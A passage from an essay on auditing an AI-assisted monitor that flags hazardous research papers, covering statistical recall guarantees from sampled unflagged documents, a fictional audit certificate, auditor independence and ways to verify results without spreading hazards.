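Most sampled papers will be plainly harmless, which should keep review time short, but a definition that covers code and full texts will lengthen it. Having two experts read every document doubles the hours.

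A year costs barely more than a quarter because the limit on misses depends mainly on the share of the unflagged pool that experts read. Suppose they read about 3.6% of it each quarter, or roughly 3,560 documents, and never find a signal. One quarter's sample limits the misses in that quarter to 80. Since the monitor found 80 signals, its recall for the quarter is at least 50%. The four samples together also limit the misses to 80, but for the whole year, in which the monitor found 320 signals. Recall for the year is therefore at least

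$$\frac{320}{320 + 80} = 80\%.$$

Testing each quarter separately to the same standard would take about 52,000 readings.

This works only if experts read the same share of every quarter's pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing documents by time period, setting a limit for each period and adding up the limits. Their method allows the share to vary between periods, but with these samples it would show a recall of only 40% for the year.

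The main disadvantage of pooling is the wait. A government that wants to know in April how well the monitor worked from January to March would get only the 50% figure, and the 80% figure would arrive after the end of the year. An operator who publishes four quarterly guarantees and an annual one makes five claims, each with its own chance of error. To keep the chance of any error among the five below 5%, the operator could allow each claim a 1% chance of error, which raises the number of documents they must read that year to about 21,700.

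### What to report when the sample contains signals

Pooling does not make a clean sample more likely. A monitor with 80% recall would miss 80 signals in a year, and about three of them would be among the 14,200 documents. The operator should therefore fix the number of readings in advance rather than set a pass mark, and publish whatever limit the readings give. The table shows the possible results for 3,000 readings in one quarter.

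| Signals in the sample | Missed signals at most | Recall at least | How often this happens with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 45% | 54% |
| 1 | 152 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 203 | 28% | 10% |

The operator should also publish a best estimate, because the limit alone makes a good monitor look worse than it probably is. Each signal found in the sample represents about 33 in the unflagged pool. If the sample contains one signal, the best estimate is 33 missed signals and a recall of 71%, although recall could be as low as 34%. If it contains none, the best estimate of recall is 100% even though the monitor may have missed some signals, which is a good reason to put the limit first.

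If the pooled annual sample contains three signals, the monitor missed at most 211 during the year, and its recall was at least 60%. A government that needs 50% recall and another that needs 70% can both compare this result with their targets without a new audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that people may compare a finished bound with any number of targets, including ones they choose later.

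If the audit finds a signal that the monitor missed, the signal goes to the people who respond to hazards, but the operator must still count it as a miss. The operator also should not extend the sample to dilute a bad result, unless the original plan allowed for an extension.

Operators who need a good chance of proving 80% recall have to allow for some signals in the sample and read many more documents. Suppose a better monitor finds 90 of the 100 signals in each quarter. Reading about 12,700 documents over the year would prove 80% recall if none contained a signal, but that would happen only 27% of the time. If experts read about 55,000 documents instead, the sample could contain up to seven signals and still prove 80% recall, and the test would succeed about 81% of the time.

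### A model certificate

The certificate below is fictional and covers one quarter in which the sample contained one signal. It follows the structure that Brundage and colleagues recommend for an audit report, which sets out the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 100,000 papers, code repositories and model pages from the attached list of sources, including 400 files that the software could not read |
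| Period | Documents released from 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Definition | Version 2, attached, with a separate rule for severity. A paper counts together with the code and weights it links to. |
| Monitor | Keyword list 7, prompt 12, and the exact version of the language model, with no changes during the period |
| Flagged pool | 2,000 documents. Experts confirmed 80 signals, and a second expert checked each one. |
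| Sampling plan | Published on 5 October, before anyone read the sample: 3,000 of the 98,000 unflagged documents, chosen at random, with no extension |
| Readers | Six experts who took no part in the original review. Two read each document, without knowing whether the monitor had flagged it. A third settled disagreements. |
| Result | One missed signal, not severe. A flagged paper reports the same capability. |
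| Guarantee | At most 152 missed signals and a recall of at least 34%, by a method that is wrong at most one time in 20 |
| Best estimate | 33 missed signals and 71% recall |
| Main assumption | The readers recognised every signal in the sample. If they had only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the limit would be about 310 missed signals, and recall at least about 20%. |
| Exclusions | Papers behind paywalls, papers with no English text, private code, unpublished research, and hazards that appear only when someone combines unrelated papers |
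| Expiry | Covers this period and this version of the monitor. A new model, prompt or keyword list needs a new certificate. |
| Auditor | Name, who chose and paid the auditor, and any other work for the operator |

The 400 unreadable files belong in the unflagged pool, where experts may draw them for the sample. If the operator left them out, the guarantee would not cover them. The auditor can add a few hundred flagged documents to what the experts read, so that they don't know whether the monitor flagged a given document.

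Publishing the plan first prevents the operator from choosing the sample size or the rule for doubtful papers after seeing the results. Scientists already do this for experiments, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits of AI companies. They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, so that it lapses or drops to a lower level when one of them changes.

### Who should do the audit?

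The 95% in the guarantee covers only bad luck in the sample, not an operator who removes embarrassing papers from the list before anyone draws the sample. Brundage and colleagues treat trust in the operator separately and define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take most of what a company tells them at face value, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. A certificate should therefore state what the auditor checked and what they took on trust.

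An operator can audit its own monitor quickly and cheaply, without showing hazardous papers to anyone new. Such an audit is enough to find faults and publish a record of the search. It only weakly supports a recall figure, because the operator's staff, like the barristers in the Irish insurance case, have an incentive to make the search look good. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit teams independent enough to give credible assurance on their own.

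An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient, unless the operator chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Insurers or regulators could pay instead, or an industry levy could fund the audits, though Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on which arrangement works best. Too few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI systems, and a monitor's auditor would also need biologists.

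A government body can employ people with security clearances and doesn't depend on the operator for income, and a law could give it the power to demand documents. But governments may lack technical staff, and Brundage and colleagues note that they seldom publish their evaluations of AI systems, with the UK AI Security Institute a partial exception. If the agency doing the audit also runs the monitor, it is auditing itself.

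The best arrangement is probably an outside auditor whom the monitor's funder chooses and pays. A government body would receive the full results, including the missed signals, and have its own experts reread some of the sample without seeing the first verdicts. Its role would resemble that of the body Brundage and colleagues propose for "auditing the auditors", which could repeat an audit and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A small research group that cannot afford all this could have another group's experts read its sample, and disclose the arrangement.

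### Checking the result without spreading hazards

Publishing the flagged papers would make the certificate easier to check, but it would also give people who want to cause harm a reading list sorted by experts. A list of missed signals could be worse, because it would also show them how to write a paper that the monitor overlooks. RAND and Epoch AI restrict their most sensitive data for similar reasons.

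The papers that experts judged harmless are much safer to list publicly, and the guarantee depends on those judgments. In the example, the auditor could release the titles of the 2,999 sampled papers that experts cleared. Outside scientists could then reread some of them and privately report any hazard the experts had missed. If a judgment was wrong, the public list would include a hazardous paper, but nothing would distinguish it from the thousands of harmless ones.

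Outsiders also need to know that the sample was random. Before the draw, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of the complete list of documents and the monitor's verdicts. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. A public lottery then determines which documents the experts read. The auditor, who has the list, can recompute the hash to confirm that the operator didn't change the list after the draw, while the public sees only the hash. Auditors have long used this approach, called commit-and-sample, to check outsourced computing work, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026).

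Special hardware could also show that the stated version of the monitor produced the verdicts. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that protects data and code from outside interference. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public registry, while the model and the test data stay confidential. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts this to a model that assesses documents, which is closer to what a monitor does. The purely mathematical alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, still takes too much computation for large language models. Neither technique can show that the operator collected the right papers or that the experts judged them correctly.

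For those questions, the public has to rely on someone who has seen everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and giving the full report to the organisation's leaders and, in some cases, regulators. They cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as a precedent. Its staff read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

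### Are such weak bounds worth the cost?

One objection is that a minimum recall of 34% or 45% tells people too little to justify hundreds of hours of expert time. Experts could find more signals by spending those hours on work flagged at a lower threshold. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 sample readings take 750 hours and turn up 0.6 missed signals on average, while another 750 hours found ten in the earlier example of a lower threshold. An operator who uses the monitor only to collect examples of dangerous research should spend the time on the lower threshold and publish a record of the search without a recall figure.

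The audit is worth paying for when somebody relies on the absence of flags from the monitor, for instance a government that has stopped doing its own searches. Even the small sample would reveal a very bad monitor. If a monitor found 80 signals but missed 320, the sample would contain about ten of the missed signals on average, and more than 99% of the time it would contain at least three.

The cost is also modest by the standards of AI auditing. At $100 an hour for experts, a year's 14,200 readings would cost between $71,000 and $355,000, before any second readings. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that their most basic audit of an AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would be sensible to start with about 3,560 readings a quarter, pooled over the year. Reading 13,000 a quarter makes sense only if someone needs a high guarantee quickly and the monitor is good enough to have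 a reasonable chance of achieving it.

### Would a certificate invite false confidence?

An error guarantee could give false assurance. In Redgrave's study of legal document review, an elusion test put the human review's recall at 100%, although the review had found 64% of the relevant documents. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits can turn into box-ticking, in which organisations work towards the measured figure and neglect what it was supposed to measure. RAND is planning a calculator that developers of biological AI tools can use to assess their own risks, and states that the calculator will not function as a safety certificate.

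Careful wording can reduce the danger. Many readers will take "95% confidence" to mean that the monitor found 95% of signals, so the operator should first state how many signals the monitor may have missed. "The monitor may have missed as many as 152 signals" is hard to mistake for an all-clear. The operator should also list the exclusions beside the result, not in an appendix, and publish every certificate, including the disappointing ones.

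Some people will ignore the figure's qualifications, but withholding it does not make them cautious, because a monitor that regularly finds alarming papers already looks as if it is working. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had no certificate and were still badly overconfident.
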